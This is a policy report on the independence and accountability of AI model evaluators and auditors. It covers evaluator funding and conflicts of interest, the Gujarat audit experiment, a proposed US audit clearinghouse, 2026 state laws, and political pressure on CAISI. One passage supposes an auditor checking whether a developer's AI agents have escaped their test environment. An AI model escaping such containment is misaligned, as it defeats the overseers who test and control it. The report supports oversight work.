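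Developers want a good result mainly when findings that name them will be published, because in private they want to find the weaknesses as much as governments do. An evaluator might therefore write a frank private report and later face pressure over the published version.

Some evaluators need the work more than others. Faculty had public contracts worth at least £26.6 million, apparently over several years, and sales of £32 million in the year to March 2024. Irregular had only "millions" in annual revenue in 2025 and named OpenAI and Anthropic as clients, so losing either would probably harm its finances. Neither company has published how much of its income comes from each developer.

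An evaluator usually has many chances to be lenient without lying. It can stop after 50 failed attacks when the 60th might have worked, describe a weakness as "limited", or leave out a comparison with a competitor. Each choice may have a good scientific reason, which makes a bad motive hard to prove.

METR was not paid for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but it let the four participating companies withdraw without public notice at any point before they approved the use of their unpublished information. The companies could also remove or anonymise that information, and METR told readers about a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

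METR said that it depends on good relations with the companies and that this affected the design. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and its account gives no reason to think that it reversed any of them. But the account shows that an evaluator can become more cautious about what it publishes even when it receives no fee.

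A company's option to withdraw silently may matter more than the wording of any passage. If a company had withdrawn after receiving a damning private report, readers would have seen a report on the remaining companies and known nothing about the missing one. The industry would have looked safer even if every published sentence were true. METR does not report that any company withdrew.

An evaluator that needs access to a developer's next model can have a conflict of interest even if the developer doesn't pay it, because it has much the same reason to avoid a dispute as an evaluator that relies on the developer for income.

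### Reasons to expect honest results

An evaluator's reputation gives it a reason to be strict. OpenAI gains little from citing Irregular's tests if nobody believes them, and a tester that missed an obvious weakness would become less useful to all its clients. This incentive works only if people can discover the mistake, which they often can when AISI, a university and a public competition all test the same model, but usually can't when the test is confidential and nobody repeats it.

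Public buyers can also punish lenient evaluators by taking their business elsewhere. This threat is probably stronger for Faculty, which sells to the NHS and several ministries, than for Irregular, whose two known AISI contracts were small compared with the $80 million it raised from investors. The threat also depends on officials sharing what they know, because a health official would not stop hiring Faculty over a poor evaluation that DSIT had kept secret.

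Another reply is that experts are scarce, so although ties to developers may cause some leniency, using evaluators without them could be worse. METR has to follow developers' increasingly complicated safety arguments, so it hires people who might otherwise work for the developers, as its founder explains in Barnes, *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*. An evaluator with no ties might miss a weakness that an experienced one would find in a day, and its report would then also be mild.

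This argument is persuasive about past jobs but less so about current contracts and shareholdings. An evaluator who used to work at Anthropic needs that experience to test the company's models well, but she could sell her shares and still do the work.

### What METR and Apollo allow

METR accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, and no other funding from them. It is funded mainly by donations, and METR's *Why donate?* says the organisation cannot accept gifts made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. This prevents a developer's staff from privately funding what their employer may not. The stated restriction does not mention investors in those companies.

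The free tokens METR receives from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and others are an important exception, because METR uses them for general research and engineering as well as for evaluations, as its *Featured Research* shows. Tokens for testing a particular model are much like access to it, but tokens for other work are closer to a donation, because METR would otherwise have to buy them or do less. METR describes the free tokens as "significant" but does not give their value.

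Apollo Research, which joined the Taskforce's network in October 2023, has almost the opposite policy on fees. It generally asks clients to pay a fair market price because it wants evaluation to become an established industry, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses fees that depend on the result, and other grants and investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Scale AI could not have met this last condition after Meta invested in it in June 2025 if it had tested Meta's models.

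Apollo's rule removes the crudest incentive, a bonus for a good score, but Apollo may still hope to be hired again. METR doesn't charge developers a fee, though it still needs them to grant it access. It can afford this policy partly because donors like its work, and it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. A new company with five employees and no wealthy supporters would probably have to charge for its evaluations, and developers are among the few possible customers.

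### Disclosure, recusal and separate teams

METR promises to disclose in its reports any conflict that it has not been able to remove. Disclosure takes little effort and lets readers decide how much to trust a finding, provided it is detailed enough. Stating that one developer provided 40% of last year's income, for example, is much more useful than "We work with several developers". Commercial secrecy often prevents organisations from being this specific. Faculty, for instance, did not tell the Guardian which companies' models it had tested.

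Recusal means that a person with a conflict takes no part in the decision. Apollo bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from working on that company's evaluation. Britain has a comparable rule for officials, which matters for AISI because many of its recruits came from developers and may have owned shares. The Civil Service Management Code requires civil servants to declare shareholdings whose value they could increase through their official position. They may not take part in decisions that could affect the value of their investments, and their department can instruct them to sell.

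Recusal works well if enough staff without a conflict remain. If AISI had four specialists in a subject and three of them held shares in the same developer, the fourth would have to test all of that developer's models alone. Selling the shares would be a better solution, though shares in a private company can be hard to sell quickly. An organisation also cannot recuse itself from its own contract, so if Faculty as a company has the conflict, moving one employee to another project does not remove it.

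A more realistic safeguard for an organisation is to separate its teams so that the people who test a developer's model do not also sell to that developer. METR restricts access to information in a similar way, mainly to prevent leaks. It sorts information, including details of its funding and its relations with developers, into six levels from public to "internally siloed", and limits who may see the most sensitive material (METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026)).

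Separate teams would help with Sanchez-Graells's worry that Faculty might use knowledge from AISI elsewhere. They would help less with his worry about biased advice, because the chief executive would still know that both teams' work affected the company's profits. The testers' pay and promotion would also have to be independent of sales to developers.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends compulsory disclosure of financial relationships and a cooling-off period, a required wait before people move between developers and auditors in either direction. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR, Apollo and SaferAI. These contributors may benefit if governments require more audits, but the two rules would restrict their own organisations.

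A one-year cooling-off period would not have kept Christiano off the Taskforce's board in 2023, because he had left OpenAI two years earlier. It also would not have addressed his tie to ARC, which was ongoing and called for recusal from any decision about ARC Evals. It might have delayed his move to OpenAI's board in 2026 if the rule also covered government advisers.

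## Ways to make paid evaluators independent

A firm that discloses its contract with OpenAI still wants OpenAI to renew it. Weakening that motive requires changing who chooses the evaluator, who pays, who sets the standard, and who checks the evaluator. These questions are older than the public institutes. In 2022, *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues) discussed how to design a system of third-party audits for AI.

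### Three ways to hire an evaluator

A government can hire the evaluator itself, as DSIT does for AISI and the European Commission does for the AI Office. The developer has no say in the choice, but the amount of testing depends on the public budget, and the evaluator may still have developers as clients.

Alternatively, developers can hire evaluators from an approved list. This requires accreditation: a recognised body checks an evaluator's competence and independence, and can later withdraw its approval. Developers pay for the tests, so the system costs taxpayers little. An approved list keeps out incompetent firms, but a developer can still choose the most lenient firm on it. If one firm out of ten has never written an unfavourable report, it will get plenty of work, which gives the other nine a reason to be more lenient too. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to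 stop developers from shopping for auditors in this way.

Under neutral assignment, a body that does not depend on any one developer picks the evaluator and pays it from a common pool. Developers may have to pay into the pool, but they can't reward a mild report or punish a harsh one.

### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that compared an approved list of auditors with neutral assignment. The auditors measured pollution from factories.

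Starting in 1996, many of Gujarat's most polluting plants needed a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid an auditor certified by the state's pollution regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for a false report.

Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees. So some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

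All 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat entered the experiment, which covered the audits of 2009 and 2010. The researchers chose about half of them at random for new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the report said.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
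- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched those of the colleges. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The remaining plants kept the old system, and late in the second year the colleges checked a sample of them too. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors had placed nearly three-quarters of their readings just under the limit, where a plant would pass without looking suspiciously clean.

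Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules reduced this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Of the 34 audit firms working in 2010, 15 audited plants under both systems, and these firms reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors do not explain the change.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). For one common measure of water pollution, this would be a fall of about 43 milligrams per litre, compared with a legal limit of 30. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants. Capping their most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the improvement came from plants far above the limit, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

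Duflo and colleagues introduced the rules as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each one. Auditors reported noticeably higher pollution as soon as the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped. The researchers also raised the money for the pool themselves, so the experiment does not show how the system would work if the plants had to finance it, or whether the plants would try to influence whoever ran it.

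### What carries over to AI

A neutral body could set a flat fee that covers the real cost of testing a model, so that no evaluator wins work by skipping the expensive parts. It could also prevent a developer from dismissing an evaluator after an unfavourable report. Once a model is on sale, a second team can buy access like any other customer and repeat the tests unannounced.

The results from Gujarat also suggest that evaluators don't have to give up all their other business with developers. Many audit firms kept working for plants under the old rules but were more honest where the new rules applied. This is encouraging for AI, where several of the most experienced testers have developers as clients.

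The shortage of qualified firms is a bigger problem. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked in the first year of the experiment. NIST chose five suppliers for its chemistry and biology tests, and some of them may have ties to the developer whose model needs testing. With so few candidates, a developer could often guess which one would get the job. There are also too few developers for random assignment to even out good and bad luck, as it would over several hundred audits.

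AI evaluation also lacks an agreed measure. In Gujarat, the limit for soot and dust was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and auditors and colleges used the same equipment and procedures. Two competent red teams can get different results on the same model because one thought of a better attack. If a recheck finds a weakness that the first team missed, that team may have been lenient, careless or unlucky, and cutting its pay without knowing which would be unfair. A bonus for every confirmed weakness would avoid this but could encourage evaluators to exaggerate trivial ones.

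Secrecy makes rechecks even harder. The colleges could turn up at a factory, but testers need the developer's help to examine an unreleased model or its internal records. The developer might also change the model between the two tests. Gujarat had a milder form of this problem, because plants knew their audit dates and could run their filters properly on those days.

The fall in pollution is less likely to carry over to AI than the improvement in honesty. Plants had reason to fear an accurate report because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of them in the year before the experiment. The European Commission can restrict a model, but American developers face no comparable federal penalty. An accurate audit might therefore reveal a danger to the public without making the developer remove it. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other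 sectors.

### The proposal for a federal clearinghouse

On 28 September 2026, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh proposed a US federal clearinghouse for AI audits in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*. It would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards and assign them to audits neutrally. Developers that chose to take part would fund it through fees. Garcia and Siegel Singh also want steady funding for new auditing firms, which would otherwise have to seek developers as clients.

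They contrast AI with cars, toys, aircraft, medicines and company accounts, where buyers do not have to rely on the seller's checks. They write that AI safety claims rely "entirely" on tests by developers or by suppliers that developers select. This is overstated, because AISI and CAISI have tested models with their own staff and METR accepts no payment for its evaluations. But all three usually need the developer's consent to test a model before release, so the developer still influences who tests it.

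Garcia and Siegel Singh want federal agencies to oversee private auditors rather than do the audits themselves. They argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the agencies' independence and expertise. One decision, *Loper Bright*, ended the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. They think Congress should give agencies the oversight job while it can still make that job meaningful.

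In January, Brundage and colleagues had recommended a less ambitious change, a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, with standards subject to final government approval. Their model is the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since 2002, but those companies still choose and pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US financial regulator supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Brundage and colleagues also called for urgent work on other ways to pay AI auditors, and the clearinghouse would be one.

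### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, four developers, North, South, East and West, join a clearinghouse that needs $12 million a year. Four audits cost $2.5 million each, and rechecks and administration cost another $2 million. Each developer pays a basic fee of $1 million, and they share the remaining $8 million in proportion to their revenue.

Four accredited firms want the work. Firm P sells red teaming to North and South, Firm Q sells it to North, and Firm R has no developer clients. East owns part of Firm S, so Firm S has an interest in how East and its competitors perform and cannot audit any of them.

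| Developer | Share of combined revenue | Annual fee | Firms that could audit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 60% | $5.8 million | R |
| South | 30% | $3.4 million | Q, R |
| East | 8% | $1.64 million | P, Q, R |
| West | 2% | $1.16 million | P, Q, R |

The draw might assign firm Q to audit South and firm P to audit both East and West. Each firm gets $2.5 million per audit, whatever it finds. West pays less than half the cost of its audit, which makes it easier for a small developer to join.

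R is the only firm that can audit North, so the draw makes no difference to North. R will audit North every year until another firm qualifies, and the two may become used to each other. This is still better than an ordinary contract, because North can't dismiss R. But no other firm could recheck R's work on North without a conflict of interest. The clearinghouse could ask the American institute's staff to recheck it, or let Q do so once Q had stopped working for North and waited a year.

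### Objections to the clearinghouse

Developers that pay for a clearinghouse could gain influence over it. In the example, North provides 48% of the money. If it left, the clearinghouse would save the cost of one audit but would still need $9.5 million and have only $6.2 million. The other three developers would have to pay about 50% more to cover the gap. Even if North never openly threatened to leave, the director would know this and might hesitate to approve a stricter standard that North disliked.

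A public draw would at least make it hard for North to arrange a lenient auditor. Softer standards are a greater danger because they apply to everyone and look like ordinary technical decisions. Congress could reduce North's power by making the fees compulsory, so that North would have to pay even if it disliked the standards. Garcia and Siegel Singh propose opt-in fees, which would probably be easier to introduce but would let North withhold payment over standards it disliked.

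Opt-in membership also lets a developer with a poor model stay away. The American institute's 2025 agreement with Scale AI had the same weakness, because developers decided whether to take a test. Large customers could give developers a reason to join by requiring audits of the AI systems they buy. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments do this, especially for health and defence.

Accreditation may be too slow for a field in which developers release new models every few months. An accrediting body needs time to agree on criteria, examine applicants and hear appeals. Established firms can wait, but a new group of excellent testers might run out of money while waiting. If the criteria prescribed particular tests, auditors might have to keep using tests that models had long been able to pass easily.

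The clearinghouse could avoid some of this delay by accrediting firms in stages. Brundage and colleagues suggest several tiers of certification and endorsements for particular specialities, so a small cybersecurity firm could start with cyber audits without showing expertise in virology. The criteria could also cover a firm's staff, records and independence, and leave the choice of tests to the auditors. This would be faster, but the reports would be harder to compare.

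The proposal is weakest against the objection that it allows political control. Garcia and Siegel Singh expect partisan influence on federal agencies to grow, yet they want the government to oversee the clearinghouse directly. An administration friendly with one developer could press the clearinghouse to withdraw accreditation from a firm that had criticised that developer. The Trump administration has already stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.

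A government that only accredits auditors has less control over a particular finding than one whose own employees do the tests, because several private firms would hold the evidence and have reputations to protect. Published criteria and a right of appeal to the courts would make it harder to punish a firm for its conclusions. Congress would have to write these protections into law, since an administration could change a voluntary policy at any time.

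### The laws and the accord of 2026

None of the new American state laws, nor the White House accord with developers, provides for neutral assignment.

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers, although California and New York had already passed safety laws for them, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 1 January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers of the largest models to hire an auditor every year if they and their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

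The developer picks the auditor and may pay it, but the payment cannot depend on the result. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, which would presumably stop Scale AI from auditing Meta. The act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a large contract for other services would count. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", but the audit rules do not require a licence or accreditation.

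The developer also writes much of the standard it is audited against. It must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks that covers ten subjects, such as its danger thresholds and the security of its model weights. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act, including by following this plan. A developer that falls short of a cautious plan could therefore get a worse report than one that follows a less demanding plan.

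The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, but the developer may require it to read documents on site and take no copies. The report must describe the method and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. The developer then has 30 days to publish it, with redactions for trade secrets or security. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation of the act and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). These sums are small for companies of this size, so bad publicity may worry them more.

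California concentrated on the auditors. Governor Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending them. These organisations may charge the companies they assess a market rate, but again the fee can't depend on the result. No developer has to be assessed, and the office of Senator McNerney, who wrote the law, calls it a voluntary framework. A developer might still want an assessment because a court can consider an audit under the state's standards if someone sues over harm from the developer's AI system.

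The bill came from Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). The January version would have created a state commission. The signed law gives the work to an existing agency, which must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Developers may therefore help write the criteria for the organisations that will assess them.

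The second Californian law creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell the audits the law covers (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Auditors pay the state an annual fee, but clients still choose and pay their auditors. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The signed law bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit.

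At the federal level, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it is voluntary. Each company promises to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A company can therefore choose an evaluator, who, unlike an auditor, need not reach a verdict.

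The accord provides for neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company would therefore choose its own auditor and presumably pay it, while the companies meet regularly to agree on standards. The auditor reports to an independent committee of the company's board, which gives it some distance from the managers whose work it examines, though the committee is still part of the company.

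| Arrangement | Who picks the evaluator | Who pays | Who sets the standard | Who checks the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant, from certified firms | The plant | The state, through legal limits | The regulator, though it rarely examined the reports |
| Gujarat, new rules | A random draw | A central pool of research money | The state, through legal limits | Engineering colleges |
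| Proposed US clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | The clearinghouse, for auditors | The clearinghouse, under government oversight |
| Illinois | The developer | The developer | The state, with much left to the developer's own plan | No accrediting body |
| California, both laws | The company that wants an audit | That company | State agency, for auditors | State agency |
| White House accord | The developer | Presumably the developer | The companies together | The developer's board committee |

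California's two laws closely resemble the old system in Gujarat, where certified auditors still told their clients what they wanted to hear. Illinois has the same payment arrangement without the certification. The comparison with Gujarat is imperfect because Illinois developers must publish their audit reports, so journalists and rival experts can look for mistakes, whereas Gujarat's regulator hardly examined the audit reports it received because it thought they were too inaccurate to use. But outsiders can't check passages that the developer has redacted, and the Illinois act entitles even the attorney general only to a redacted copy.

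Illinois and California could add neutral assignment later. The Illinois act does not seem to prevent a developer from hiring whichever auditor a clearinghouse picks. It also lets state officials accept compliance with an equivalent federal law or guidance, but only if that law or guidance requires independent audits. An opt-in clearinghouse would probably not qualify by itself.

The timetable is a more immediate problem. Illinois audits begin a year before California's register has to open, and according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the field had about a year and a half from the signing of the act to build the necessary expertise. Developers may all approach the same few firms in late 2027. Those firms could be strict with little risk of losing clients, because a dissatisfied client would have few alternatives. They might also be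 tempted to accept more audits than they could do well.

### How much an independent auditor can find out

Even an auditor with no financial reason to be lenient can write a misleading report if the developer withholds evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify.

At the first level, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can mainly assess a particular system. Current practice reaches this level at best, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI. At the second level, auditors see more confidential material, take less on trust and examine risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues think the companies with the most advanced models should reach this level soon. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors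 could rule out any deception by the company serious enough to change their conclusions.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a developer's AI agents have ever escaped their test environment. At the first level, it might ask the company for a list of incidents and check that the company had dealt with each one. At the second, it might also interview engineers and compare the list with internal records, but it could still miss an incident that nobody had recorded or mentioned. To reach the fourth level, it would need a way to establish that the records were complete.

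Public institutes face the same limit, even if they hire fully independent evaluators. The Commission's power to fine developers for false answers should make deception riskier, but it does not make it impossible.

The levels also show why a yearly audit may be too infrequent. A developer can change a model or its safeguards within days, and Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to expire automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold. They propose regular reviews of things that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions, and new checks after a major release or a serious incident.

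An Illinois auditor will have to describe its method and the type of information it reviewed, but it will not have to give an assurance level. In 2028, two developers could both publish reports of substantial compliance, even if one auditor had interviewed staff for weeks and the other had mostly read what the company sent it. Readers would have to work out the difference from the auditors' descriptions of their methods, as far as the redactions allowed.

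## Accountability: who answers for the network's work

Accountability means that one party must explain its actions to another party that can question it, judge its answers and impose consequences, such as withholding a payment, dismissing an official or cutting a budget. Even an accurate auditor's report can change nothing if nobody has to respond to it. A supplier that publishes its results online is open, but it is accountable only if somebody who reads them can make it do better.

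Accountability can conflict with independence. A minister who can dismiss the head of an institute for careless work can also dismiss her for an unwelcome finding. So the minister also has to answer to somebody and give reasons that others can check.

### From subcontractor to legislature

In the safeguards survey AISI commissioned in 2024, the subcontractors answered to Faculty, Faculty to DSIT, AISI to ministers, and ministers to Parliament. Most of the paid work in this field has a similar chain of accountability.

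| Who has to explain | To whom | Possible consequences | Where the link is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subcontractor | Supplier | The supplier withholds payment or finds a replacement | The institute has no contract with the subcontractor |
| Supplier | Institute, through its ministry | The ministry rejects the work or ends the contract | A loose specification gives few grounds for rejecting anything |
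| Institute | Minister | The minister replaces its head or changes its tasks | The minister may want a particular answer |
| Minister | Legislature | Legislators ask questions, change the law or cut the budget | The minister may not reply, or may say the matter is secret |

Information gets lost at each step between the subcontractor and Parliament. If a subcontractor overlooks a way around a filter, an AISI researcher may notice the omission in a weekly meeting. The minister will probably see a one-page summary, and a member of Parliament may see only the contract notice, which may not name everyone who did the work.

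Developers are mostly outside this chain. They lend models to AISI and CAISSI voluntarily and can ignore the testers' findings. Companies can also limit the access of the private evaluators they hire, or stop using them, as Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) points out.

### Two directors in three months

The chain of accountability at the American centre, CAISI, broke near the top when the White House asked its director, Collin Burns, to resign four days after he took the job in April 2026. It did so after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time, and some officials thought the dispute was the real reason, Hindustan Times reported.

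Burns's old job raised a legitimate question for the White House, but the government presumably knew his career history when it chose him. In August, a member of Congress was still asking the Commerce Department, which formally runs the centre, to justify his removal.

Chris Fall, who had been an adviser to the deputy commerce secretary, replaced Burns and resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a department official indicated everyone had understood the appointment as interim from the start. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then also became acting head of the centre, which still had no permanent director in November. NIST is a large agency with many other laboratories, so for months the centre had no full-time head who could speak for it with full authority.

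### What the centre stopped publishing

In May 2026 White House officials told CAISI to take down its announcement of access agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI while they completed an executive order on AI testing. The removal took away the official text that Congress could have held CAISI to, although Axios and other outlets had already reported the agreements.

President Trump signed the order on 2 June. About a week later, Hindustan Times carried a Wall Street Journal report that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order. The centre kept testing models and working with other agencies.

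The halt was partly due to a disagreement over who should be in charge. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted security to count for more in model testing. Other officials complained that the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. There was also a real security concern, since models such as Anthropic's Mythos could carry out cyberattacks, and a public report on one might help an attacker.

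By November the Associated Press was reporting that the centre had "stopped publishing its research". This is too broad, because at least three documents appeared after the halt:

- NIST lists the centre's assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June.
- In July the centre and AISI published a preliminary assessment of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.
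- On 24 November NIST published the centre's draft guidance on measuring uplift and invited comments until 22 February.

The centre therefore still published guidance on methods and at least some findings about Chinese models, but none of these documents assesses an American model. Khanna (2026), a letter to the Commerce Secretary, cites press reports that the latest assessments of Chinese models left out whether the models spread propaganda or censor their answers. The administration's AI Action Plan had instructed CAISI to study this and publish the results "as appropriate", which gives officials a lot of discretion.

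If this pattern holds, a hospital choosing between a Chinese and an American model could read the government's findings about only the Chinese one. Those findings might be correct, but readers would have reason to suspect the government of publishing the weaknesses of foreign products and withholding those of domestic ones.

The halt was supposed to last while the government put the order into effect. Officials finalised the testing framework in August, so that reason for the halt was weaker by November, unless they were still working on other parts of the order.

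### Letters from Congress

Republican senator Ted Budd objected in June, although the Associated Press dates the first questions from Congress to August. In a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, he asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). He supported a role for the National Security Agency in testing, but argued that other researchers could build on published findings and that CAISI's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models. He set no deadline for a reply.

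More letters followed in August. Five Democratic senators wrote on 3 August, after the administration made Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. They wanted an unclassified explanation of how the government decided to restrict a model, with a classified annex if necessary, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. The senators accepted that the security concerns might be real. But they argued that officials using powers delegated by Congress must keep Congress "fully apprised" of what they do, according to CyberScoop.

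One of the five was Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Members of that committee routinely read classified material, so a lack of permission probably doesn't explain why Warner had to ask in an open letter how the government judges a model.

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition from China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August. He asked Lutnick to give specific reasons, by 1 September, for the two directors' departures, the removed announcement and the blocked reports. In one question Khanna assumes that the White House forced Fall out, although he writes elsewhere in the letter that Fall resigned. This carelessness makes it easier for the department to respond to the mistake and ignore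 his other questions.

The department had a poor record of answering such letters. In October Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained that in nearly two years the department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests or produced any documents in response (House Science Committee Democrats, *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests*, 2026). Her complaint covered all the department's work, not AI specifically. She demanded a reply by 6 November.

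Lofgren and Khanna could question officials but could do little if nobody answered. Their party was in the minority in the House, and a committee normally needs the support of its chair or a majority to issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. Republicans could issue subpoenas, and some shared the Democrats' concerns, but they mostly worked through legislation.

Their main effort was a bill to write the centre into law, sponsored by the Republican Jay Obernolte. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The bill would give CAISI $20 million a year, twice its regular budget. Obernolte thought the centre needed closer to $100 million and proposed an amendment for that amount, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew exactly what the centre would require.

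A law would make it harder for an administration to close the centre or quietly take away its work. Transformer adds that more stability might help it recruit. But a law that only set a budget and a list of tasks would not stop officials from blocking the next report. To prevent that, Congress would have to require the centre to publish its assessments, with limited grounds for withholding them.

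The dispute has also reached the courts. In *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, Hale (2026) reported a lawsuit against federal agencies in early September, amid criticism that they had disclosed very little about how they test models. A court can order an agency to release documents, but this usually takes much longer than the few months between model releases.

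### Closer to the White House

On 12 October The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. CNA, which carried a summary of the report, added that Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to co-manage the centre. On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two former officials who did not want to be named, reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

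There is also a new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates the federal government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it and reports to the President and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. An instruction to CAISSI might now come from Kratsios, Cairncross, Clayton or the Commerce Secretary.

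Supporters of the move think it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Events earlier in 2026 support this view. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government restricted it, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Transformer concludes that the tests had little influence on the decision, which came out of a contest between senior officials and business leaders. A White House official blamed the planned move on coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Kratsios told the House in July that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources".

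In Britain, closeness to government seems to have helped AISI. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and according to Transformer the institute has more influence across government than its American counterpart. But the British government has not stopped AISI from publishing, so outsiders can compare at least some of its findings with what ministers do.

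Critics of the American arrangement fear that officials could alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. The Associated Press gives no example of an altered finding, but outsiders would be unlikely to notice one while the centre published nothing about American models. Close ties to industry are therefore much riskier when the centre does not publish its findings.

Informal reporting also leaves no public document stating who was in charge. If a finding disappears, Lutnick can refer Congress to the White House, and the White House can refer Congress back to the Commerce Department. Congress could question Kratsios and Cairncross, who both hold Senate-confirmed posts, but it first has to know which of them gave the instruction. A written agreement could let the centre brief the White House first and leave the decision to publish with the director of NIST.

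OpenAI, one of the companies CAISI tests, was among the centre's most active defenders. It held talks with officials about preserving the centre's powers and in June called for the centre to have more money and responsibilities. OpenAI may think the testers are good. It may also prefer a civilian agency that tests by agreement to security officials who might delay a release. Either way, a tester whose political support comes from the companies it tests has a reason to avoid offending them.

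### Britain's ordinary checks

AISI has no statute of its own. Ministers created it inside DSIT and renamed it without a vote in Parliament. They could close it the same way, so it has no more legal protection from closure than the American centre.

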